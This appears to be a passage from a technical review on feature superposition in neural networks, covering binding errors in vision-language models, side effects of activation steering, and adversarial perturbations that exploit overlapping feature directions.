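Research on prompts with many instructions uses a related method to separate the difficulty of a pair from the difficulty of each member. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) measures the correlation between failures on the two instructions in each of 601 pairs, comparing only prompts with the same number of instructions. Without this control, any two instructions would seem to conflict, because models fail each instruction more often when a prompt contains more of them.

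Another geometric measure besides overlap also predicts these failures. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models*, measured how far a model's representations depart from the way expressions combine. Their measure accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new kinds of combinations. This can't be compared with the 4% for single two-hop questions, because the tasks and outcomes differ. But a model may fail because it never learned a consistent way to combine representations, and overlap between the parts could be a symptom of that.

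### Changing the overlap

To show that overlap causes the failures, an experimenter would have to change the overlap between two concepts while preserving the model's ability to use each one. SCAN suits this test because the networks trained on it are small and need little compute. The experimenter could pick pairs of words at random, so that meaning or frequency doesn't favour the chosen pairs, and add a training penalty that pushes their directions apart while leaving the training commands unchanged. If overlap causes failures, new commands that combine these pairs should become easier than commands that combine other pairs. Pushing the directions in a second random set of pairs together should make commands that combine those pairs harder.

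The same change is harder to make in a trained language model. Rotating one concept's direction away from another also moves it away from the directions that later layers read, so the model may fail for that reason alone. The experimenter would need to compare the result with rotations of the same size that leave the overlap unchanged, and check that the model still answers questions about each concept alone.

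Adding noise would test the proposed mechanism more directly. An and Du found that noise systematically degrades the representations of combined expressions, but the theory behind the interference score predicts more specifically that the same amount of noise will do the most damage to combinations whose directions overlap most, even among questions that the model answered with equal confidence before the noise was added.

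None of these experiments would show why the directions overlap. As with shared neurons, training the same network at several widths would help, because overlap between concepts with similar meanings should remain even when the network has plenty of dimensions.

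## Errors that grow with the number of objects in an image

If interference builds up as more features become active, a network should make more errors on crowded images, especially when the objects are easy to confuse. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, have made errors of this kind. Most researchers who study these errors attribute them not to superposition but to the binding problem, the difficulty of tracking which colour belongs to which shape.

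### Search, counting and description

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which newer models have since replaced. They varied the number of objects in an image and how many features the objects shared.

In the visual search task, models had to determine whether an image with 4 to 50 distractors also contained a target. In disjunctive search, a single feature distinguished the target, as with a green circle among red circles. All four models had perfect accuracy at every number of distractors. In conjunctive search, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so only the combination of colour and shape identified it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number increased.

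In the counting task, images contained 1 to 20 objects. The models were very accurate up to about five objects and much less so from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical.

The third task was to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, which might lead a model to report a yellow X. Errors increased with both the number of triplets and the number of objects.

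When Campbell and colleagues showed pairs of objects in separate images instead of all together, GPT-4v's accuracy at reporting all their features rose from 85% to 100%.

### Binding errors without overlap

Suppose a network represents a scene by adding up the directions of all the features in it. A red square and a blue circle then give the same vector as a blue square and a red circle:

red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle

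This happens even if the directions for red, blue, circle and square are all perpendicular. A linear readout recovers every colour and shape exactly, but no decoder can determine which colour belongs to which shape. If the network detects a red circle by adding the readings for "red" and "circle", the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 both for a real red circle and for the scene with a red square and a blue circle.

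Interference, unlike a binding error, can occur with a single object. If the directions for red and orange overlap, an image of one red circle also gives a reading for orange. More dimensions could remove this error but not the binding error. Fixing the binding error requires a different code, such as a separate vector for each object or a feature for each combination of colour and shape.

Superposition would play a larger role if a network had a separate feature for each combination of colour and shape. Representing ten colours and ten shapes separately takes 20 features, but representing every combination takes 100. Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors imply shared colour and shape features, because dedicated representations for each combination would not interfere. That is true only if the dedicated representations don't overlap, and in superposition they would.

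### Objects and active features

Superposition predicts more interference when more features are active, but Campbell and colleagues varied the number of objects. Their conjunctive search images contain two colours and two shapes whether there are 5 objects or 50. In the counting task, the models counted distinct objects better than identical ones, even though 20 distinct objects have 20 colours and 20 shapes and 20 identical objects have only one of each. If interference depended only on the number of distinct active features, the models should have counted identical objects better.

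Mistakes in binding colour to shape can't explain this result either, because swapping the colours of identical objects changes nothing. Campbell and colleagues attribute it to greater use of the same representational resources. The models may have trouble using position to tell identical objects apart.

These models also store an image in many vectors rather than one. The three models that Savietto and colleagues studied turned a synthetic test image into 256 vectors, each for a different part of the image. An extra object in one corner doesn't necessarily add anything to the vectors for another corner. Its features can interfere with those of other objects only where the network combines information from several parts of the image.

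Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much difference this makes in DINOv2-Large, a vision model that produces both a summary vector and a vector for each part of the image. Their images contained 18 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. They trained probes to detect which of the 64 colour and shape combinations were present. The best probe on the summary vector recovered 48.5% of this information, while a probe on the part vectors recovered 92.2%.

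The summary vector behaves partly like the sum in the example. Linear probes recovered less than 1% of the information about combinations that remained after subtracting what can be inferred from the colours and shapes alone, while probes that could multiply activations together recovered 38%. Vision-language models generally receive the vectors for the parts, so most of the binding information should reach them, whether or not they use it.

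Crowding can also cause errors by hiding objects. Huang and colleagues lowered the camera in three-dimensional scenes so that objects blocked one another more, and the share of binding information their probes recovered fell from 59% to 45%.

### Newer models

In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) repeated the search tests in June 2026 with a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Every model had perfect accuracy when colour alone was enough to identify the target. The table shows their accuracy on 50 conjunctive images with 32 letters each, where guessing would give 0.50.

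| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 |
| o4-mini | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended reasoning | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 |

At this size, the strongest models therefore showed almost none of the failure that Campbell and colleagues found. GPT-4o's result fits *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), which reports that the model's accuracy on conjunctive search declined as the number of distractors rose from 0 to 99, but stayed flat on disjunctive search.

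Reasoning in words may account for some of the improvement, because it lets a model examine objects one at a time. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 used about five more reasoning tokens for each additional letter. But Claude Opus 4.8 did equally well with a median of about five tokens per image in total, so lengthy written reasoning isn't always necessary. Effort that grows with the number of items also doesn't prove item-by-item search. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) notes that in humans, parallel processing with limited capacity could also explain this growth.

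Most errors in Wick's experiment were missed targets. The simple sum predicts false alarms instead, because a red L and a black T should together look like a red T. A tendency to answer "no" when unsure could hide these false alarms.

Claude Opus 4.8 also made an error that does not involve binding. It reported a tilted bar in 49 of 100 images that contained only vertical bars.

Counting improved too, at least for small numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 97% of the time and GPT-5.5 99% when counting one to four Ts among as many as 32 letters. Larger counts can still be difficult for other models. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports exact counts in 32% of cases for Qwen3-VL-32B and 25% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Marking the objects so that the model could handle them one at a time raised Gemini's accuracy to 43% but Qwen's only to 35%, and Qwen's average error doubled.

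Other explanations for miscounting involve neither binding nor superposition. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates counting into three steps, any of which could fail, namely recognising the objects, representing their number and putting that number into words. *CountVideoBench* (2026) suggests that training is a cause, since the image-caption pairs from which many image encoders learn contain almost no information about number. It also cites VLMCountBench, a test with simple geometric shapes, in which models counted reliably when an image contained only one type of shape. That result is hard to reconcile with Campbell and colleagues' finding that identical objects were the hardest to count.

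### Causes inside the network

Campbell and colleagues mainly tested proprietary models and could not examine their activations, so they did not measure overlap. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, examined the internals of the open model Qwen2-VL-7B while it completed a caption that described all but one of the objects in an image. They found that the model first works out the position of the undescribed object and then uses it to look up the object's colour and shape. Swapping the position information of two objects made the model name the other object's colour, with an efficacy of 93–99%.

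They also varied how much the objects shared features while holding the number of objects fixed. With nine objects, accuracy was 99% when each had its own colour and shape, and 89% when the objects were all the combinations of three colours and three shapes. The harder images contain 6 distinct features and the easier ones contain 18, so the errors can't come from a larger number of active features. With 16 objects, more sharing of features lowered accuracy from 79% to 59%.

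The position information was weaker when objects shared features. Assouel and colleagues replaced it with the average from images with little sharing in which the missing object was in the same place. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy, raising it from 89% to 94% with nine objects and from 59% to 70% with 16. Because the replacement gives the model the correct position, the result shows that poor position information contributes to the errors, but not why the information was poor. One possible cause is overlap between the vectors for different positions, in which case some binding errors would result from interference.

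Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents objects largely through shared colour and shape features. The similarities between its representations of different objects correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected if objects share features, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if each combination of features has its own representation. During visual search, the model's attention went mostly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

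Errors can grow with the number of objects in an image even when the colour and shape directions are perpendicular. Attention weights each object in proportion to the exponential of a score. Suppose each feature that matches the target's colour or shape adds 4 to the score, so the target scores 8 and a distractor with one matching feature scores 4. The target then gets 93% of the attention with four such distractors, but only 53% with 49. If the 49 distractors match neither feature, the target gets 98%, so errors can grow faster when distractors share a feature with the target.

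Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained the model to point to each object in turn by writing its coordinates. After training on images with up to ten objects, it could also count 11 to 15 objects, while a version trained to answer directly dropped to 0% accuracy on the larger counts. They conclude that attending to objects one at a time avoids the interference. However, the direct version had never seen a correct answer above ten, so it may have learned not to give one.

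Savietto and colleagues come closest to testing overlap itself. They measured the cosine between the target's vector and that of its most similar distractor in images with 2 to 40 shapes. When they grouped images by this cosine, its correlation with accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 for images with the target and between −0.69 and −0.88 for images without it. The models made errors of both kinds, missing targets and reporting absent ones.

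However, these vectors represent whole objects, such as a red square, and they overlap mainly because the objects share a colour or shape. If "red square" is the sum of a red direction and a square direction, and "red circle" is built the same way, their cosine similarity is 0.5 even when all the colour and shape directions are perpendicular. The binding explanation predicts this overlap.

The number of objects is a further confound, since an image with more objects is more likely to contain at least one distractor similar to the target. With six colours and six shapes, 10 of the 35 other combinations share a feature with the target. If the distractors are independent random draws from those 35, the chance that at least one shares a feature with the target is 29% with one distractor and 97% with ten.

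*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) proposes comparing how strongly two visual features share neurons with how often a classifier confuses them. This would test the link without requiring crowded scenes, but features can share neurons and still have perpendicular directions.

### Separating binding from interference

An experiment could fix the number of objects and vary how much their features overlap. Researchers would first measure the direction for each colour on images of single objects, then show the network scenes of nine objects, each with its own colour and shape. The colour directions would overlap little in some scenes and a lot in others.

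Similar colours are easier to confuse for many reasons, so the two sets of colours should be equally far apart on the colour wheel. This may be possible, because Savietto and colleagues found that the overlap between hues falls with distance at first, then rises again for some distant hues. They also found that overlap was a better predictor than distance of the models' confidence in judging colours (correlations of 0.78–0.84, compared with 0.60–0.66).

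The two explanations make different predictions for scenes with the same number of objects:

| Change or observation | If binding is the cause | If interference between features is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Colours overlap more, but no objects share a feature | Little change in errors | More errors |
| More objects share features, while the overlap between different features stays the same | More errors | No increase, since fewer distinct features are active |
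| The question concerns one colour, such as "Is anything orange?" | Few errors | Errors remain, and increase with overlap |
| The model reports a wrong colour | It usually belongs to another object in the image | It may not appear in the image at all |

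## Side effects of steering and ablating features

Experimenters have more control over interference when they steer or ablate features than when they use hard questions or crowded images, because they choose which direction to add or remove and can then observe what else changes.

### How large the side effects should be

Let a and b be the directions of two unrelated features, both of unit length. Steering along a with strength s replaces the activation h with h + sa. The reading along b then changes by

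b·(h + sa) − b·h = s(a·b)

which is s times the cosine between the two directions. With a cosine of 0.3, steering at strength 5 raises the reading of b by 1.5. If b normally has the value 1 when it is present, a text that has nothing to do with b now gives a higher reading than a genuine example. Steering the opposite way lowers the reading by the same amount.

At the steered layer, this is true by algebra. Superposition also predicts that the model's output changes, and changes more when the overlap is larger. That prediction can fail, because later layers may read b along a different direction or filter out small changes in the reading.

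Steering one feature also changes the readings of many others. If steering changes the intended feature's reading by s, the lower bound on total squared overlap implies that the squared unwanted changes add up to at least s²(d − m)/m for d features in m dimensions, averaged over the features one could steer. For 100,000 features in 1,024 dimensions, that is about 97 times the square of the intended change, although a typical unwanted change is only s/32. If the directions are random, no other feature is active, and a feature counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, steering at strength 5 should cause only about 70 false detections, while steering at strength 10 should cause about 5,500.

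*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines collateral damage as the squared change along a non-target feature, averaged over all such features. If features point evenly in all directions, this average is the squared length of the steering vector divided by m, the number of dimensions in the activation space, so only a shorter vector does less damage. If features cluster in some directions, two steering vectors with the same effect on the target can do different amounts of damage.

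The predicted side effects of ablation depend on the method. Setting a latent to zero subtracts its current value times its direction, so it changes nothing on inputs where the latent is inactive. Projecting a direction out of the activation also removes whatever other features contribute along it. If only feature b is active and its direction has a cosine of 0.3 with feature a's, projecting out a's direction lowers the reading of b by 0.3², or 9%.

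### Other causes of side effects

Steering along a can change b for reasons other than interference. Feature a may cause b in the model's computation, as when a model steered towards French writes more accented letters. The steering direction may also contain several features, like the "French" direction that includes Paris. Strong steering can also move the activation outside the range that later layers received in training. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) says such states may be "ungrammatical" to the model.

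Two control experiments help to tell these causes apart:

| Cause of the side effect on b | Steering along b instead of a | A random push of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Changes a, with the same sign | Changes many features slightly |
| b is a real consequence of a | May not change a at all | No particular effect on b |
| The direction for a also contains b | Depends on what the direction for b contains | No particular effect on b |
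| The push leaves the normal range | Causes similar general damage | Causes similar general damage |

The entry for interference in the middle column assumes that the network reads each feature along the same direction in which it writes it.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines statistics that measure how well a contrast separates two sets of activations. In synthetic superposition, these statistics strongly tracked whether the contrastive direction matched the true feature, but only weakly reflected the overall structure of the superposition. In language models, they predicted how well steering worked. These results are correlational, but they suggest that poor steering results may reflect a poorly estimated direction more than how crowded the layer is with features.

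### Early evaluations

In 2024, Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE latents related to social bias and political views. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed little for steering factors between −5 and 5 but fell sharply beyond that range. Both interference that takes effect only above a threshold and activations pushed outside their normal range would produce this pattern.

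Steering also had side effects within the safe range. Turning up a latent for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent for immigration increased it by 3.9%.

These two political views often go together in text, so the model may have learned a real connection between them. In preliminary tests, Anthropic found that prompting the model had on-target and off-target effects comparable to those of steering. A prompt doesn't add a vector to the activations, so this result also supports a cause other than overlap. *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses the term "entanglement" for side effects of one safety behaviour on another, and notes that fine-tuning also causes them.

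Similarity in meaning between features can't easily explain a loss of general ability. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning, and that an increased tendency to refuse did not explain the drop. Goyal and Daumé treat preserving fluency and unrelated abilities as one kind of specificity and preserving related behaviours as another. Changes in unrelated abilities are the better evidence for interference, though they could also occur because steering pushes activations outside their normal range.

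An average score can hide such changes. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones.

Researchers, including Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), have also used SAE latents for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a model. Gong and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Khoriaty and colleagues and by Muhamed and colleagues, as evidence that editing latents suppresses unwanted abilities with fewer side effects than fine-tuning the whole network. An edit that acts only when a latent is active should leave the model's behavior on most other inputs unchanged. But fine-tuning changes a network in many more ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of overlap.

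### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, initiative and the disclosure of uncertainty. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B along contrastive directions derived from prompts that encourage or suppress each behaviour. They used five steering strengths, all within a range where the text stayed coherent, and had another language model score the outputs for every behaviour from 1 to 4. They defined the side effect as the slope of a behaviour's score against the steering strength.

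Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the length of the push alone is unlikely to explain the side effects. Interference between nearly random directions is also unlikely to be the main cause, because a random direction overlaps with the model's features about as much as a typical unrelated feature does and should therefore have had similar side effects. This second argument would be weaker if later layers respond less to random directions than to directions that occur naturally.

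A single axis from elaborate to terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. For example, steering towards initiative also tended to produce longer explanations. Answer length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects. The contrastive directions may share a component for elaboration, or one kind of elaboration may lead to others.

The cosine similarity between steering directions predicted side effects poorly. In 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, steering towards one behaviour increased the other, but steering towards the second decreased the first. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't account for these opposite effects. On behaviours held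 out from the fit, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five other similarity measures explained 23%.

Interference can be asymmetric if a network reads features along different directions from the ones it writes. Ong and colleagues made a better forecast by allowing for this. From unsteered text, they learned a map that predicts how a direction changes over the next four or five layers, then read the result with a probe for each behaviour. The method correctly predicted the sign of 68–78% of the side effects it flagged as major, so side effects are partly predictable from the network's ordinary activity. But the map includes real connections between features as well as interference weights, so its success doesn't show which caused the side effects.

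### Latents with unrelated descriptions

Gong and colleagues tried to exclude similarity of meaning by pairing latents whose descriptions were unrelated. They used Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, small models with public SAEs for every major part of every layer. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from the texts that activate it. An embedding model then turned the descriptions into vectors to measure how similar they were.

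The researchers drew target latents at random, 180 from Pythia and 480 from GPT-2. For each target, they selected other latents with dissimilar descriptions and sorted them into five groups by the cosine between their directions and the target's, from below 0.1 to above 0.4. They then steered the model along a selected latent's direction while it completed sentences that called for the token that most activates the target.

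The effect of steering was measured as the relative change in a score. Each possible next token received its highest similarity to any of the tokens that activate the target most. The score was the average of these similarities, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities.

Steering shifted predictions further towards the target when the overlap was larger. This held in two regressions that controlled for description similarity and layer type, one of which also controlled for the score before steering. The shift was about a hundred times smaller in GPT-2 than in Pythia, but about ten times smaller when Gong and colleagues kept only targets whose own direction clearly affected the output.

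The relationship is good evidence that overlap can affect the output, though it is close to what the algebra guarantees. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.4 to the target has a component of 0.4 along the target, so steering along it partly steers along the target too. Beyond the algebra, the experiment shows that this component still influences the predictions after passing through the later layers.

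Gong and colleagues did not test whether the effect is proportional to steering strength and overlap. For each sentence, they tried strengths between −20 and 20 and kept the best result. This discards the predicted sign of the effect. It also makes even a useless direction look slightly effective, because the best of several noisy results tends to be positive. Their comparison with random latents is therefore more informative than the size of the shift.

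The score can also be misleading. In one of their examples, the target latent responded to expressions of sadness and the steered latent responded to good or bad outcomes of events. Steering on the sentence "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly" made "grateful", "blessed" and "excited" more likely. These are emotion words like "sad", but they express the opposite feeling, and the two latents are related.

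### Why the latents overlap

A shortage of dimensions can't by itself explain the largest overlaps. The cosine between two random directions in Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional residual stream has a standard deviation of 0.044, so a cosine of 0.4 is nine standard deviations from zero. A set of 32,768 random directions would almost certainly contain no pair that close, yet Gong and colleagues found 459,229 pairs with cosines above 0.4, dissimilar descriptions and close counterparts in the other model.

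Hidden similarity of meaning is one possibility. When Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for less obvious relations, at least one of them found a relation in 27.7% of the pairs. For example, one latent responds to the letters "acher" and another to researchers who study the minimum wage, and both fit the surname Wascher. In a second test, GPT-5-mini compared a high-overlap pair with a low-overlap pair whose descriptions were about equally similar. It judged the high-overlap pair more closely related in 64.3% of cases, so controlling for the descriptions did not remove all similarity of meaning.

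The overlaps also recur across models. Steering vectors based on pairs that the two small models share shifted the predictions of larger Llama and Gemma models towards some kinds of target. But the apparent interference weights that Bricken and colleagues and Olah and colleagues studied differed between random seeds. Overlaps that recur across models look more like a product of the training data, such as the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues describe, or an artifact of SAEs, whose latents may not be true features.

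Another result fits the interference explanation poorly. Gong and colleagues steered along a gradient computed from the token that activates a latent most, instead of along the latent's own direction. This shifted the predictions about ten times as much, but the effect now hardly depended on the overlap between the latents. Gradients for the target latent even worked less well than gradients for the other latents.

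Gong and colleagues point out that these gradients are not tied to the overlaps between latents, and that the latents are somewhat arbitrary. A fairer test would sort the results by the cosine between the gradient and the target's direction, the overlap that should matter. Until someone runs that test, the stronger method provides little evidence that overlap causes the shift.

Strengthening or suppressing an individual neuron generally had a larger effect on the output if the neuron was connected to more groups of latents. However, neurons connected to more than 500 groups had a very large effect when strengthened but a smaller effect than less connected neurons when suppressed. Polysemanticity could explain the general trend, but neurons with many connections may also be influential because they have large weights or affect every prediction.

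### Training a model with less overlap

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) directly varied the overlap between feature directions. They further trained an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, an open model with two billion parameters, with a penalty on the squared dot products between the SAE's directions. They then inserted the SAE after the 13th of the model's 26 layers, so that all information had to pass through its latents, and used LoRA to adapt the model to it. They trained one version without the penalty and three with increasingly strict penalties. All four versions solved about the same number of math word problems.

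They also derived an upper limit on the average squared gap between the output after an ideal edit and the output after the real one. For unit-length directions, the limit is proportional to

(d − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²)

where μ is the mean squared overlap, K the number of active features, σ² the variance of their values, and δ the strength of the edit. The term with δ² comes from steering, and the one with Kσ² from ordinary interference between active features. The SAE has 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, so (d − 1)μ can't fall below about 27. A penalty can therefore reduce the overlap but not eliminate it.

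For the main experiment, Miller and colleagues identified 12 latents for male first names and chose 30 word problems about a man or boy. In each problem, they switched off the latent for his name wherever it was active and added the direction for one of the other 11 names. Testing every ordered pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strictest penalty, while mathematical accuracy did not change significantly. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, and the new name again appeared more often with stricter penalties.

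These percentages measure whether the edit works. To measure side effects, Miller and colleagues compared the answers with and without the edit using ROUGE-L recall, the share of tokens in the original answer that reappear in the same order in the edited one. If the original answer has 100 tokens and three of them are the name, a perfect swap scores 0.97. A score of 1 means the edit removed nothing, so a failed swap can score higher than a perfect one.

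They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often each latent was active in the two answers. A lower divergence means fewer changes inside the model, and zero means the latents were active equally often in both answers. The table compares the model with no penalty to the model with the strictest penalty, and includes two smaller experiments in which they swapped animals or locations instead of names.

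| Concepts swapped | Recall, no penalty | Recall, strictest penalty | Divergence, no penalty | Divergence, strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 0.763 | 0.773 | 0.222 | 0.214 |
| Animals | 0.761 | 0.819 | 0.259 | 0.246 |
| Locations | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.236 | 0.182 |

With the strictest penalty, the edited answers about animals kept more of the original wording. The answers about locations did not, but they had less room to improve because the solutions often don't mention the location. The paper's main text reports the significant gain in recall for locations, but the figures in its appendix show it for animals. The divergence fell most for locations, so the two measures differ on where the penalty helped most.

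The results for names are also uneven. The two milder penalties gave recalls of 0.746 and 0.730, both worse than the 0.763 with no penalty. If less overlap reliably reduced side effects, both values should lie between 0.763 and the 0.773 reached with the strongest penalty. Miller and colleagues trained only one model for each penalty, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of examples but not the variation between training runs, which could be as large as the small gain for names.

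The penalty changed other things besides the overlap. The version with the strictest penalty used about two thirds as many latents as the version without one, and each model had adapted to its own SAE. Names also have similar meanings, so the penalty may have separated latents that overlapped because of that similarity. In that case, a reduction in side effects would show that overlap causes them, but not that a shortage of dimensions caused the overlap.

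Even so, this design comes closest to isolating interference, because it changes the overlap between features and then repeats the same edits. Gong and colleagues could only sort existing feature pairs by cosine similarity, so some other property of the high-similarity pairs might explain their results.

The same four models would allow a more direct test. Each latent that Miller and colleagues report kept its number and meaning in every version, so an experimenter could follow individual pairs as their overlap changes. The experimenter would steer along one latent at a fixed strength, both positively and negatively, and measure the other latent's reading a few layers later, using several training runs for each penalty. An effect due to interference should shrink as the two latents' directions move apart, and its sign should match the sign of the cosine between them. If one feature is a real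 consequence of the other, the effect should remain even when their directions are perpendicular.

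## Adversarial perturbations that follow overlapping directions

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that a person would hardly notice but that makes a network give the wrong answer. On ordinary inputs, interference usually stays small because few features are active and their overlaps partly cancel. An attacker can choose changes whose effects all have the same sign, so they add up.

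### How small overlaps add up

Suppose an attacker can slightly change every feature value in a layer, and the changes δⱼ have a total length of ε, meaning that their squares add up to ε². The reading of a target feature i along its own direction then changes by

Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)δⱼ

For a given ε, this sum is largest when each feature's change is proportional to its overlap with the target. The reading then changes by ε times the square root of the target's total squared overlap with all features, including its overlap of 1 with itself. For d evenly spread unit vectors in m dimensions, that total is d/m, so the reading can change by at most ε√(d/m).

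With 100,000 features in 1,024 dimensions, an attacker can change the reading by at most about 9.9ε, even though the attack changes a typical feature by only 0.003ε. If all the directions were perpendicular, the limit would be ε. A random perturbation of the same length would typically change the reading by ε/32, about 1/300 as much as the best perturbation.

Ordinary interference depends on how many features are active, while the limit on what an attacker can do depends on all d features, including those that don't normally occur together. A network can therefore be reliable on ordinary inputs and still be vulnerable. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) makes a similar point about computation in superposition. Its reliability results average over inputs chosen independently of the feature directions, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses inputs using those directions.

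The calculation overstates what an attacker can do to a real network, because attackers can change pixels but can't set each feature separately, and a ReLU with a negative bias removes small errors. However, Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that larger errors still pass into the next layer, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again.

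### Vulnerability in toy models

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features represented per dimension.

They then used a more conventional attack, which follows the gradient of the loss, on 30 models trained with different levels of sparsity. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed pairs of opposite directions. The dip may occur because each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so the attacker has few overlaps to combine.

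Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how sparse the features were, which also changed the inputs they attacked. They argue that this should make the trend look weaker than it is, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open for an attack to pass through. Changing the number of dimensions while keeping the kind of data the same avoids most of this problem.

### A classifier with a known right answer

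Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a classification task in which each input is a list of numbers, and each number is evidence for one of k classes. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence. Linear networks compress the list into m dimensions, then compute a logit for each class. The networks were more than 95% accurate.

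The task makes it possible to recompute the right answer after an attack. If the attacker adds enough evidence for class B that B has the most, B becomes the right answer. Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer.

Let wᵢ be the direction along which the network writes input i, and v_A the direction along which it reads class A. To make the network answer B instead of A, the attacker has to increase the gap between their logits, (v_B − v_A)·h. Changing the input by δ changes h by Wδ, where the columns of W are the directions wᵢ, so the gap grows by

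(v_B − v_A)·Wδ = δ·Wᵀ(v_B − v_A)

For a fixed length of δ, a dot product is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction, so the best perturbation is proportional to Wᵀ(v_B − v_A). This is the difference between the two class readouts, mapped back from the compressed layer to the input. Each input changes in proportion to the dot product of its direction with v_B − v_A.

In a small example from Stevinson and colleagues, an attack meant to turn an A into a B also changes the evidence for an unrelated class, C. The network reads and writes A, B and C along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The best changes to the evidence for A, B and C are then in the ratio −1 : 1 : −1.41, so the attacker changes the evidence for C the most. If C's direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, the ratio is −1 : 1 : 0 and the evidence for C doesn't change. Both versions have three classes in two dimensions,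 so the attack depends on how the directions are arranged as well as on how many there are.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations found by projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the gradient step by step. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and found perturbations was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.

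This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network Wᵀ(v_B − v_A) is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. A method that follows gradients should find it whether or not any directions overlap. The cosines confirm that the attacks follow the network's geometry, but only the controls show that overlap makes the attacks succeed.

### What happens without the overlap

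When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength that Stevinson and colleagues tried. With perpendicular directions, each logit depends only on the evidence for its own class, so any change to the input that changes the network's answer also changes the correct answer.

They also varied the number of classes for two fixed widths. The table shows the share of inputs that the networks classified correctly under attack.

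| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Both the number of classes and the overlap increase from left to right in each row, and having more classes could by itself make a task easier to attack. The table suggests that this isn't the main cause, because the network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions was right 87.2% of the time, while the one with 8 classes in 2 dimensions was right 11.1% of the time.

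In another control, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts.

### Attacks that transfer between models

An attack designed for one network often works on another trained separately. The formula suggests that this happens because rotating all of a network's directions together leaves every dot product unchanged. Two networks with the same arrangement of directions therefore have the same best attack, even if their individual activations look completely different.

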